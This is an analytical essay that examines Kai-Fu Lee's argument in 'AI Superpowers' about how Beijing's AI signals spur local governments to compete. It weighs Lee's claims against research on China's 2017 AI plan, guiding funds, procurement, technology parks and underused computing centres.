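# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI Superpowers" on Beijing's Signals and Local Governments' Response

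## Kai-Fu Lee's book and its argument about China's government

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), subtitled *China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, is a book about artificial intelligence by a computer scientist who became a venture capitalist in Beijing. Much of it concerns Chinese internet companies, the jobs that AI may destroy and Lee's cancer. Lee also argues that the Chinese government promotes a technology such as AI by announcing a goal rather than managing development in detail. Local officials who want promotion then compete to meet the goal with public money. They waste a lot of it, but Lee thinks the result is worth the waste.

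Lee was born in Taiwan and went to school in Tennessee. He took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with a speech-recognition system that his adviser, Raj Reddy, still calls a major breakthrough. He worked on speech at Apple, set up Microsoft's research lab in Beijing in 1998, and later headed Google China. He resigned in September 2009, four months before Google in effect closed its business there. Within three days of resigning, according to a profile in The Wire China, he had announced $115 million for the investment firm now called Sinovation Ventures. In 2023 he founded 01.AI, a Beijing company that builds language models. A Boston publisher released "AI Superpowers" in English in September 2018, and its main audience was American. US senators read advance copies, and the investment firm's site ran an article on the book headlined "Sinovation Ventures' Blunt Advice To U.S.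 Tech Businesses About China's Rising Clout".

### The age of implementation

Lee's argument begins with the claim that AI has had only one real breakthrough, deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns a single task, such as recognising faces or approving loans, from a huge number of examples. He called it the only breakthrough in sixty-two years in a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He argued that an "age of discovery", in which the best researchers decided which country led, had therefore given way to an "age of implementation", in which engineers apply a known method to one industry after another. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, those engineers need only be competent.

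The book lists four things a country needs in such an age, in a passage that the study guide SuperSummary quotes: plenty of data, "tenacious entrepreneurs", well-trained AI scientists, and "a supportive policy environment". Lee thinks China is strong in all four, though not equally, and he usually gives data the most weight. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a Chinese company has three to four times as many users as an American one, and three to four times as much data on each user because Chinese people pay, travel and order dinner through their phones. He multiplies the two and gets roughly ten times the data. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show how much ten times the data improves a product.

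Lee calls the entrepreneurs gladiators, founders who started by copying American websites and survived a market in which every rival copied them back. He concedes that the United States leads among top scientists, with ten of the world's perhaps one thousand "super experts" for each one in China. But he believes China has more of the next hundred thousand and many more of the next million, and that these people matter most in an age of implementation. Stanford Engineering quotes him as saying, "Young AI engineers will suffice." Government comes last in the book's list and again in Lee's 2020 account of China's advantages for Project Syndicate.

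Much of the book's argument does not depend on the fourth ingredient, government support. The data come from consumers, and market competition produces the entrepreneurs Lee calls gladiators. He says young Chinese crowd into AI engineering because it pays well. His forecast of mass job losses does not depend on Chinese local governments either. When interviewers press him about state money, Lee firmly plays down its role. In *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru Kai-Fu Lee*, he told the South China Morning Post that Chinese venture capital grew up on American and European capital, with "nearly zero government contribution". Guiding funds, the public funds that invest in companies, usually through private venture firms, arrived when that system was already in place. He said they added fuel but were not the catalyst.

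Lee's claim about the government matters more when AI moves beyond phones into banks, hospitals and roads. Driverless vehicles are the clearest case. In June 2018, in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, Lee gave China and the United States even odds in this field, though he said the United States clearly led in the technology. He considered the odds even because of Chinese policy, without which his reasoning would put the United States ahead. He expected Chinese officials to speed up adoption, with no truckers' union able to slow it down, and early adoption to bring in the data China needed to catch up.

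The claim matters most for self-driving vehicles, where Lee is also least sure that known methods are enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *Kai-Fu Lee*, he said that data alone would probably solve trucks on highways, but that a car that can drive itself anywhere would probably need technology that nobody yet had, and that the United States had the advantage there. A year earlier, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that his general assumption that no second breakthrough like deep learning is coming "may very well be wrong", and that if one came the United States would probably lead again. The claim about government has the same weakness, because local officials can pay for offices, test roads and first customers, but Lee doesn't suggest that they are good at funding discoveries.

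### From Beijing's goal to the surviving companies

Lee's account of how the government helps is scattered over the book and several interviews. Put in order, it has six steps.

1. Beijing names a goal. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Less than two months later, Lee writes, the central government issued a plan with benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and the aim of making China the centre of AI innovation by 2030.
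2. Local officials read the goal as a route to promotion, since a city that does well in a favoured field reflects well on whoever runs it.
3. Cities and provinces compete with money and projects. They offer subsidies to companies that move in, and they set up investment funds, incubators, research parks and roads fitted with sensors.
4. Private firms do the innovating. Officials supply money and infrastructure and mostly leave the choice of companies to professional investors.
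5. Much of the spending fails.
6. The companies and methods that survive are valuable enough to justify the whole cost, and other cities copy what worked.

The second and third steps are the core of the theory, and Lee explained them most plainly to Fridman. He said Chinese officials compete because each wants a more successful city, which helps them win their next political post. Each has a budget they can spend on AI, biotechnology or energy, and those who get results are rewarded: "the city shines, the people are better off, the mayor gets a promotion". Some cities, he said, gave cash to clever researchers in the hope that they would start companies. Others paid laboratories to spin off companies, or recruited Chinese scientists from abroad. Lee said the results were mixed, but guiding funds worked best, and "now every city has a guiding fund".

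The rest of Lee's argument depends on an assumption in that short sentence about the mayor. A city can look successful without its people being better off, at least for the few years until the mayor moves on. Lee's mechanism therefore rewards the right behaviour only if the superiors who decide promotions can tell a working AI industry from a new building labelled "AI", and he doesn't say how they would.

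In Lee's account, Beijing's announcements also influence private people directly, without the help of an ambitious mayor, though he doesn't separate this second route from the first. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that after the AI plan came out, banks that had read it became more willing to buy AI software, and the companies in his portfolio sold a lot more, though "it wasn't government money". The drive for "mass entrepreneurship and mass innovation", which began in 2014 and which Lee treats as the model for the AI plan, had earlier changed families' attitudes. When he started his firm, he had to wine and dine recruits' parents and fiancées to persuade them that a start-up was a respectable place to work. Five years later he no longer had to. Lee credits this to "the power of the central policy, not the dollars that went in". If he is right, a goal announced in Beijing could have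 large effects even where the contest among officials produced nothing but empty offices. It would also be hard to tell afterwards which route had caused them.

Lee's best-known verdict, "highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective", describes steps five and six as they played out in the entrepreneurship campaign. James McGregor, a friend of Lee's, quotes it from an advance copy in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee's forthcoming book, 'AI Superpowers'*, and describes bureaucrats all over the country under Party pressure to "out-incubate each other". The AI plan was barely fourteen months old when the book appeared, too young to have produced much waste or many survivors, so for AI Lee was forecasting the last two steps by analogy with that campaign.

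The book's one early figure is that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, surpassing Americans for the first time. Lee presents this as a response to Beijing's call, but the plan came out in July, so about half of that year's investing came before it. Lee himself dates the excitement in China to AlphaGo's match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The same enthusiasm may have led to both the investment and the plan.

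### Neither a plan nor a market

In Lee's account, China's central government signals its priorities but supplies neither the method nor, as far as he knows, the money. He spent much of his 2018 book tour explaining this to American readers, who tended to picture Chinese industrial policy as large payments from Beijing. Under central planning, a ministry would decide what the country needs, allot capital and give each producer a target. Lee calls the local response to Beijing's signals "crowdsourcing", because cities and provinces try different projects and nobody in Beijing has to know in advance which are good ideas. Nanjing, which has good universities, puts its budget into research parks. Zhejiang province builds a highway that can communicate with cars, and Suzhou builds a district with human drivers on the upper level and autonomous cars below. Asia Society's *Dr. Kai Fu Lee*, an account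 of a talk he gave in the month the book was published, reports the same point, that the policies are not "top-down reform agendas" and merely set the stage for cities.

The officials making the investments spend public money and hope to gain a better post rather than a profit, so this isn't a free market either. In a guiding fund, for example, the city becomes a limited partner in a private venture fund, which means it puts in money but has no say over which companies get it. If the fund does well, the city gives up part of its profit to the fund's managers and sometimes to the other investors. It accepts a worse return because it wants the companies. Lee also leaves to the state whatever private firms can't afford to build, and he usually compares this to President Eisenhower's interstate highways.

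Lee told Fridman that the arrangement resembles a lean start-up, the Silicon Valley practice of trying many cheap versions of a product and keeping what works. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a start-up learns that it has failed when customers stay away and its money runs out, while a city with an empty incubator still has its tax revenue. The city's officials also have every reason to call the incubator a success. The copying that Lee admires will spread whatever looks good to other officials, whether or not it worked.

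Lee's final judgement, that the winners pay for the losers, applies a venture capitalist's reasoning to public spending. A venture fund can check this by setting its gains against its losses, but checking it for a country would require knowing what the cities spent and which companies would have existed anyway. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that guiding funds were "quite successful" and that most of the accelerators, the short training programmes for start-ups, were not, but he gave no figures for either.

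### Lee's position

Lee has seen this system more closely than almost anyone else who writes about it in English, and he has a financial stake in it. His venture firm, Sinovation, manages about $3 billion and has a portfolio of more than 400 companies. The Wire China reports, based on corporate records, that many of its limited partners are Chinese government bodies, including the finance bureau of the city of Xiamen, which invested roughly $68 million. Some of Lee's own investors are therefore examples of the practice he describes, in which a city gives money to a venture firm and lets professionals choose the investments.

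This makes him a good witness on the terms public investors accept, what his companies sell and to whom, and how hard it is to hire. He is a weaker witness on what happens inside a city government or a Party personnel office, where he has no comparable view. "No government consults me on anything," he told the Council on Foreign Relations. When a reporter asked about Made in China 2025, Beijing's best-known industrial policy, he said he had not studied or read it. His statements about mayors' motives are an intelligent outsider's inferences from the money that reaches him.

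Lee has a financial interest in praising the state's help, since the tool he rates highest, the guiding fund, pays firms like his, and a book announcing the rise of Chinese AI helps a portfolio of Chinese AI companies. But he also had reason to play down the state's role and present Chinese start-ups as ordinary private businesses. His firm, Sinovation, closed its American office in 2018 but kept its stakes in American start-ups until 2021, while Washington was growing suspicious of Chinese money. Describing a government that helps a great deal but steers very little suits both interests. Lee is also subject to that government's pressure. Weibo, the Chinese social network, suspended his account for three days around 2013, when the authorities were reining in prominent commentators. By 2015, according to The Wire China, his once outspoken posts had become decidedly apolitical.

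The same profile calls the book ghost-written. This is a reason to rely less on its exact wording and more on the interviews, where Lee answers in his own words, though it has little bearing on whether the argument is true. In the interviews, he is most believable when he speaks against his own interest. He admits that America leads in research and that his main premise is shaky, and he says that most accelerators disappointed, even though his own firm began as something close to one. His praise for guiding funds needs support from people who don't receive money from them.

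## How the 2017 plan was meant to move local officials, and whether it did

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets goals for three dates and gives a target size for the AI industry at each, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
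|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

Even the plan's first target was ambitious. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an Oxford University report, Ding (2018) compared it with a market-research estimate of about 15 billion yuan for China's AI industry in 2017. By that estimate, the plan called for tenfold growth in three years. Ding also found the line between "core" and "related" industries unclear, which left local governments room to count generously.

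Most of the 2017 plan is a list of technologies the government wants, including polar robots, unmanned ships, smart pastures, surgical robots, software that helps courts analyse cases, and quantum methods for machine learning. The plan is much vaguer about how to develop them. It has no overall budget and relies mostly on existing funds. It calls for national AI industrial parks, AI "hackerspaces" much like the incubators of the mass entrepreneurship campaign, and local trials that other places can copy. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for carrying out the plan, with annual assessments of progress. The plan doesn't mention the promotion of officials. The central step in Lee's theory is an inference about how officials would respond to such a document, and Lee wasn't the first to publish it.

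### A wish list

Matt Sheehan gave much the same account seven months before Lee's book came out, in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), published by MacroPolo, a research group at the American Paulson Institute. Sheehan thought the plan worked more as a "wish list" than as a plan, and he contrasted it with China's high-speed railways. In about ten years the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of high-speed track, more than the rest of the world combined. Central officials designed that network, and state-owned companies built most of it. The AI plan also has an ambitious goal set by the centre, but private companies have most of the energy and skill. AI also has hundreds of separate uses, and Sheehan considered central planning "too blunt of a tool" for them.

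On this reading, the headline goals that alarmed foreigners were too abstract for a Chinese mayor to act on. They take up 530 words in English, while the list of tasks takes up 6,704. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, compared the tasks to a child's list for Santa, with little idea of how to achieve them except by spending money. Sheehan agreed with the description but thought Creemers underrated the list's effect, because it named hundreds of things Beijing wanted and let officials choose which to pursue.

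If the incentive works, an official who sees that the cabinet has backed AI by name would look through the list for something that suits the area. Local chiefs move between posts often, so it has to be something the official can finish before leaving. That favours purchases and demonstrations over research into the theory of machine learning, where a breakthrough might take a decade and would probably happen in another city. One of Sheehan's examples is a branch of the Beijing police that spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. Another is Xiong'an, a new city whose transport officials could offer its streets to Baidu's self-driving cars.

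Superiors then have to notice what local officials do, and they can easily see a published plan, an agreement with a famous company or a conference. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, names eight provinces and cities that held AI conferences in 2018 and describes local governments competing for the same few speakers, such as Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu. Superiors can also see output figures, but local governments supply them, and Zeng notes that local officials have a record of inflating economic data. Superiors in a provincial capital would find it much harder to tell whether a hospital's new software helps its patients. The incentive should therefore favour announcements most, then applications, then research. When MacroPolo later mapped a selection of local AI projects, it found them heavily concentrated on specific applications, though the national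 plan had also asked for fundamental research.

### Do results win promotion?

Sheehan concedes that the Party doesn't publish its criteria for grading officials, so he, like Lee, is inferring that AI now counts. The classic evidence for a promotion contest is about economic growth. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied the careers of China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with better economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. The result held across a range of statistical checks, and many economists have since used it to help explain China's growth.

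Li and Zhou's study supports Lee's theory only indirectly. It covers provincial leaders, while Lee mostly talks about mayors, and its data end more than twenty years before the 2017 plan. Growth is also a broad measure with an official statistic. A mayor who builds an AI park gains nothing from the pattern Li and Zhou found unless the park raises growth before the mayor leaves, or unless superiors reward the park itself, which is the point in question.

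Political scientists also disagree about how much performance counts next to personal ties with senior leaders. The city of Beijing does not fit the promotion contest well. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, a 2024 study of provincial policy by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, found that Beijing did not issue a long-term AI plan citing the national one until May 2023. They suggest that Cai Qi, the city's Party secretary from 2017 to 2022, was so close to Xi Jinping that he had little need to prove his loyalty with a quick response. This is a guess, and Beijing did act on AI in the meantime, opening the country's first national AI pilot zone in 2019. But if they are right, the contest matters most to officials who lack a patron.

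Zeng offers a motive that doesn't depend on promotion. Local governments have had the main responsibility for their own economies since the market reforms of the late 1970s, so they want companies, investment and skilled workers. A mayor with that motive would court AI companies even without a signal from Beijing, so it matters whether the courting began before the 2017 plan.

### Which came first

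Local governments had begun planning for AI before the 2017 plan. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with that plan, and notes that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Zeng, using a Chinese research firm's count, reports that 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. All 14 issued more after July 2017, but Zeng considers many of these to be old plans with small changes and a new label, which helped the provinces get support from the central government. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, described a bureaucracy "lurching into motion" well after large technology companies had invested heavily.

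Zeng concludes that Beijing mostly upgraded local initiatives to a national plan, so that policy moved from the bottom up. The dates don't quite support this. Zeng cites Guangdong's plan for intelligent manufacturing, from February 2016, but Beijing had launched Made in China 2025, its programme for advanced manufacturing, nine months earlier. A central policy called Internet Plus had named AI as an emerging industry in 2015, and four central agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Some of the provinces that look early may have been responding to earlier, less prominent signals from Beijing. Zeng does trace a few provincial plans back to 2009, though these probably had little to do with the deep learning that Lee writes about. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, had a related doubt about Zeng's later book on the subject. He found strong evidence that China's AI policies have many sides,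 but was less persuaded that they lack unity.

The 2017 plan probably sped up local AI policymaking. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Ding wrote that it spurred more than 20 provinces to issue at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. That is around 20 a year, up from 10 a year in 2015 and 2016, though the doubling is only approximate because the two counts come from different people using different definitions. The increase fits a more modest version of Lee's first three steps, in which officials use the central signal to decide which of their existing projects to enlarge and advertise.

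### The 48% figure

Lee's own evidence of a fast response is much weaker. Peng (2018) explains in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* that Chinese start-ups received 48% of AI venture funding, whoever supplied it. Lee mistakenly treats that figure as the share supplied by Chinese investors. It comes from CB Insights, an American firm that tracks investments in start-ups. The firm also recorded 20 US-backed deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, twice as many as in 2016.

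The rise was steep. China Daily reports from the same research that Chinese start-ups had only 11.3% of the world total in 2016, and that this total grew by 141% to $15.2 billion in 2017. On those figures, their funding rose from about $0.7 billion to about $7.3 billion in a year. (Peng gives the world total as $12.5 billion, which would make the 2017 figure $6 billion.) A good part of this came from a few huge deals. Five companies, including the face-recognition firms Face++, SenseTime and CloudWalk, together raised more than $1.4 billion.

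Investors usually negotiate deals of that size for months, so some of the money that arrived in the autumn of 2017 was probably under negotiation before the State Council published the plan. An annual total can't separate that money from money that the plan attracted. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) put the United States back in first place in 2018, with $9.7 billion, or 52.3% of the world's AI venture investment, which implies a world total of roughly $18.5 billion. But according to a Chinese count that Zeng cites, the AI industry in China alone raised 148 billion yuan that year, or more than $20 billion. These counts differ too much to support an argument based on one country's share in one year.

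### What the provinces wrote

Provincial governments' own targets are better evidence of a contest. Zeng added up 11 provinces' 2020 targets for their core AI industries and got 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target, without counting the other 20 provinces. One estimate that Zeng cites put the entire national industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. Each province had a reason to set a high target and no responsibility for the total. Shanghai alone aimed for 100 billion. Sichuan aimed for 50 billion, the same as the city of Beijing, which has nearly 30% of the country's AI companies.

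To see what the provinces wanted, Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial documents from 2017 to 2022, mainly by searching two databases for titles containing "artificial intelligence", and compared the provinces' AI plans with the national one. The national plan has 14 references to international competition and eight to national security, while all the provincial plans combined have 11 and four. Some, including Shanghai's and Jiangsu's, have neither. Provincial officials wrote instead about competing with one another. Anhui's officials wrote that a main reason for their plan was that other provinces had already published theirs. This is fairly direct evidence of the rivalry Lee describes, and it shows that a policy can spread before anyone knows whether it works.

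Khanal and colleagues then asked why some provinces responded more than others. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome when there are too few cases for ordinary statistics. The conditions were the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its universities and research institutes, its income per head, and its political weight, measured by how many members of the Party's Central Committee were born, studied or worked there. Provinces tended to have a long-term AI plan if they had strong universities, or both strong companies and political weight. High income was part of both combinations that went with issuing many policies. Seven of China's 31 provincial governments still had no long-term plan in May 2023, and most of them had few AI companies. Officials' ambition evidently wasn't enough to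 produce a plan in those provinces, or else officials there saw better ways to get ahead.

Their findings on speed are less reliable. They date Anhui's plan to July 2020, three years after the national one, but they record the gap as 623 days and class Anhui among the fast provinces. They may well be right to suggest that some governments hurried to show loyalty by copying the central text with little thought for local conditions, but these dates can't establish it.

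Guangxi, a poor region on the border with Vietnam, comes closest to Lee's picture. It issued 20 AI policies in the period, more than either Beijing or Guangdong, and in 2019 it held the first of a series of AI summits with Southeast Asian countries. None of the four conditions explains why it was so active. Khanal and colleagues credit the enthusiasm of Guangxi's leaders, especially Chen Wu, its chairman at the time, who hoped that AI would bring trade. They didn't examine whether promoting AI helped his career.

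### Chips and other exceptions

Lee's description of a central government that sets a goal and leaves the method and the money to others doesn't fit computer chips. According to Ding, a national chip fund had raised more than $20 billion by early 2018 and had a goal of $138 billion. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build AI chips by 2021 with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40. Sheehan treats chips and military projects as exceptions to the wish list. A ministry has reason to manage chips more like a railway, since a chip either meets its specification or doesn't, and few companies can make one.

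Chips may be closer to the Chinese norm than AI is. Ding (2023), in *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, argues that Chinese industrial policy usually stresses self-sufficiency, a few favoured national companies and military demand, and that the government has been more flexible with AI. If so, Lee's account explains how China promotes AI software, but not how it promotes technology in general. Even in AI, the central government pays for some work. In February 2017 it made AI research a "megaproject", a status that brings substantial funding. It also named four large companies to a "national team". Sheehan thought the title mostly recognised positions they already held, and Nesta notes that membership doesn't shield them from competition.

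Local officials also had more than one set of central government goals to choose from, and more than one ministry to satisfy. The May 2016 plan had given four agencies responsibility for AI. The 2017 plan put the science ministry in charge of implementation, and Ding reports that the number of offices involved later grew to 15. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own action plan with concrete measures for 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation*.

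That freedom may have been greatest in the first few years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy. Bartley argues that the Party now treats AI as a security matter and is asserting more central control, pressing local governments and private companies to follow national security goals. Officials under that pressure have less room to choose what suits their city, so the local experiments that Lee admired would become less varied.

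## What local subsidies, funds and incubators produced

The mass entrepreneurship campaign, which Lee treats as a precedent for the AI plan, produced new premises for start-ups. His main example is a street in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where officials replaced bookshops with start-up cafés, investors' offices and incubators, which give young companies cheap desks, advice and introductions. By Lee's count, subsidies created 6,600 new incubators after Premier Li Keqiang took up the campaign's slogan in 2014, quadrupling the national total. In 2019 Lee told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the campaign had built 8,000. The figures are roughly compatible, since quadrupling implies a rise from about 2,200 incubators to 8,800.

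Lee thought the incubators gave venture investors a strong "pipeline" of start-ups. Confirming that would require comparing their tenants with similar companies that had no incubator, not just counting openings. Most of the incubators predate July 2017, so they show how local governments respond to a central signal but are not results of the AI plan.

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study of Chinese-language sources for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, dates the boom in guiding funds to 2015–2018. It attributes the boom partly to central policy and imitation among local officials, much as Lee would, but also to Beijing's new restrictions on other kinds of local spending. Some cities therefore used funds to keep spending despite those restrictions, a motive Lee doesn't mention.

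### How a guiding fund shares gains and losses

Suppose a city puts 30 into a fund and private investors put in 70. To attract them, the city agrees to cap its own gain at 10% of its investment. The table leaves out the managers' fees.

| Outcome | City, equal terms | Private, equal terms | City, gain capped | Private, city's gain capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund doubles | +30 | +70 | +3 | +97 |
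| Fund halves | −15 | −35 | −15 | −35 |

The cap raises private investors' profits when a fund succeeds but doesn't reduce their losses when it fails, so they still have a reason to choose carefully. It also makes them willing to join worse funds. If a fund can only double or halve in value, private investors on equal terms with the city break even when the chance of doubling is one in three, as does the fund as a whole. With the cap, they break even at about 27%. Between those odds, they can expect a profit from a fund that should lose money overall, and the city pays the difference. On the investment alone, the city needs five funds that double to make up for one that halves, though it might accept these terms if the companies bring enough jobs and taxes.

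Luong and colleagues report that some governments also cover other investors' losses. If the city in the example bore the first 30 of any loss, private investors would lose only 20 when the fund halved, and they would need only about a 17% chance of success to break even on average. That would remove much of the caution Lee values in professional investors.

All of this assumes that the other investors want a profit. Most guiding funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their money from what officials call "social capital", which sounds private but often comes from state-owned companies and banks. In four Shandong provincial funds, the government and provincial state-owned companies supplied over 80% of the capital. According to a former senior official, guiding funds attract state companies because they can say they were following policy if they lose money, whereas they would be blamed for losses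 in an ordinary venture fund. A better share of the profits won't do much to discipline investors who mainly want to avoid blame.

Lee's description of the city as a passive limited partner fits only some funds. A 2019 survey by Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm, found that government finance or state-asset departments had final approval over investments in 29% of guiding funds. In others, professionals chose the companies, and many cities moved toward this approach after their own officials had chosen badly.

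### What the funds did with the money

Luong and colleagues report that by early 2020, China had 1,741 guiding funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. Funds did not always spend the money they raised. In 2018, national auditors checked a group of provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment.

Local funds often lacked companies to invest in. Many regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies, and a 2017 review of more than 60 local funds found that many still had to invest half their money locally. Some managers responded by choosing companies that barely qualified. In Dalian, a port city in the north-east, 11 of the 15 projects backed by one sub-fund fell short of expectations, and eight of those were in court when the fund withdrew. Funds meant for young companies often invested in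 safer ones. According to 2018 figures, only about 25% of guiding-fund investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage, while 31% went to mature companies.

Some local efforts also succeeded. The city of Weifang built a fund around one local manufacturer that had developed an eight-speed automatic gearbox but couldn't afford a production line. The fund supplied 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt. This account comes from the city's finance director, so it isn't neutral, but it shows a fund solving a specific problem for a company that already had a product.

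Much of the evidence on failures comes from auditors, who look for problems, so it can't show how common each one was. Luong and colleagues still conclude that guiding funds are very likely better than the older alternatives of state ownership and cash handouts to favoured companies. This supports Lee's ranking of the tools, but not his confidence that the spending paid off.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers more favourable evidence. It traces the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds, and finds that $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Government funds are spread more evenly than private venture funds, which cluster on the rich coast, so they reach companies in poorer provinces where private investors rarely invest.

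Before the investment, the companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software as the government-backed ones. The government-backed companies' output then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies still had the higher total. A company that starts with less can grow faster in percentage terms while adding fewer products. For example, a company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, compared with 300% for one that goes from three to twelve.

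Among AI companies with both government and private investors, 71% received government money first. This figure excludes companies that received government money but never attracted a private investor. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly, especially if the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors take the government's choice as a sign that a company is promising or fits upcoming policy. Investors may also take it as a sign that the company has useful government connections.

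The study describes patterns and doesn't isolate the effect of the money. Fund managers may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway. A stronger test would compare companies that a fund narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Beraja and colleagues say no one has yet shown that the innovation justifies the investment. The finding that most helps Lee's argument is that weak-looking companies with government backing often grew fast, which would be surprising if the funds had mostly given money to officials' friends.

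### Purchases, subsidies and parks

The best causal evidence concerns government purchases, such as the Beijing police branch's order for tracking software. A police contract gives a company revenue and can also give it access to surveillance video, which it can use to train products for shops and offices. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to separate the effect of the data from the effects of the money and the connections.

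A contract counted as data-rich if the police agency's area had more new surveillance cameras per person than the median. After their first police contract, companies with data-rich contracts increased their commercial software output by about two more products over three years than companies with data-poor ones did. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it less likely that police in camera-heavy areas had simply hired faster-growing companies. Output for government customers also rose, so the police work didn't crowd out commercial work.

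This supports Lee's belief that a local government can help a company by being an early customer. It also shows a cheap way to encourage innovation, because the police had already paid for the cameras. But the result comes from an industry that depends on images of faces, and a hospital or a court may not hold data as useful to a software company. The evidence counts products but not their sales, and it doesn't account for harm to the people on camera.

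Subsidies for moving to a city are much harder to defend. In early 2018 MacroPolo described a Nanjing development zone with an 8-billion-yuan AI venture fund and 5 million yuan in research subsidies for each company that set up there. A company can earn such a subsidy by moving from another Chinese city, which leaves China with the same number of companies as before. The fund's size is also poor evidence of spending. If it raised the same share of its target as funds did nationally, it would end up with about 3.5 billion yuan. Nesta gives a worse example from Tianjin, whose much-cited $15 billion AI fund was not an annual budget, was not limited to research, and did not represent money actually spent.

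The effect of a technology park is also hard to separate from other causes. Nesta treats Hangzhou's AI Town, a district set aside for AI companies, as one of the more substantial local efforts. But Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba, and AI engineers would start companies there without a special district. A full AI Town would be a success for the city only if enough of its tenants would otherwise have gone elsewhere or never started.

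### Idle computing centres

The largest local AI projects are now computing centres, and the sums are much bigger than Nanjing's. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a 100-billion-yuan data and computing park was planned for a barren island in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong. By then Jiashan, a little-known county near Shanghai, had opened the first part of a 5-billion-yuan centre.

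*全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. It cites an estimate that the centres use about 30% of their capacity on average. A government-backed research academy found similarly low use in 2025, when customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion available hours of chip time. The commentary attributes the low use to local officials' competition for promotion. Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient in computing power, but progress towards that goal is hard to show in a report, so officials build centres and report the investment and the number of racks. Those reports leave out the cost of running a model, which matters to companies. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the pattern of rewards for visible projects better than anything Lee described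 in 2018.

Yet Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says its cloud has almost no idle chips. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that the surplus is in weaker chips, where incompatible software and poor coordination keep customers away. A Shanghai data-centre manager told a November 2026 conference that places with cheap electricity lacked customers, and that capacity ran short at peak hours and sat idle at others (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). Some idle time is normal, so 30% use doesn't mean that 70% of the money was wasted.

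*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts China's data centres building by building. It finds high vacancy overall, a legacy of an industry built for small customers, but reports that companies fill new AI centres remarkably fast. Not all local governments built too much, but many built the wrong kind of data centre in the wrong place. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had cheap power and a location close to Beijing as well as its local government's help, and has attracted enough large customers to become one of the biggest clusters in Asia.

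The data centres' owners are often local-government financing companies that already have heavy debts, so many can't easily afford to build capacity that goes unused. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) reports that Guizhou, an indebted province in the south-west, keeps expanding its data centres even though researchers see limited benefit for the local economy. Unused AI chips lose value every year, while an empty incubator can at least become an ordinary office.

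### Beijing's response

Xi Jinping complained about the duplication in July 2025, saying that local governments always proposed the same few things, such as AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Yet 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities named AI in their development plans for 2026 to 2030, and 257 named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft. This suggests that officials do not simply follow the latest signal from the top. They may agree that not every province should develop AI but think that other provinces should be the ones to stop.

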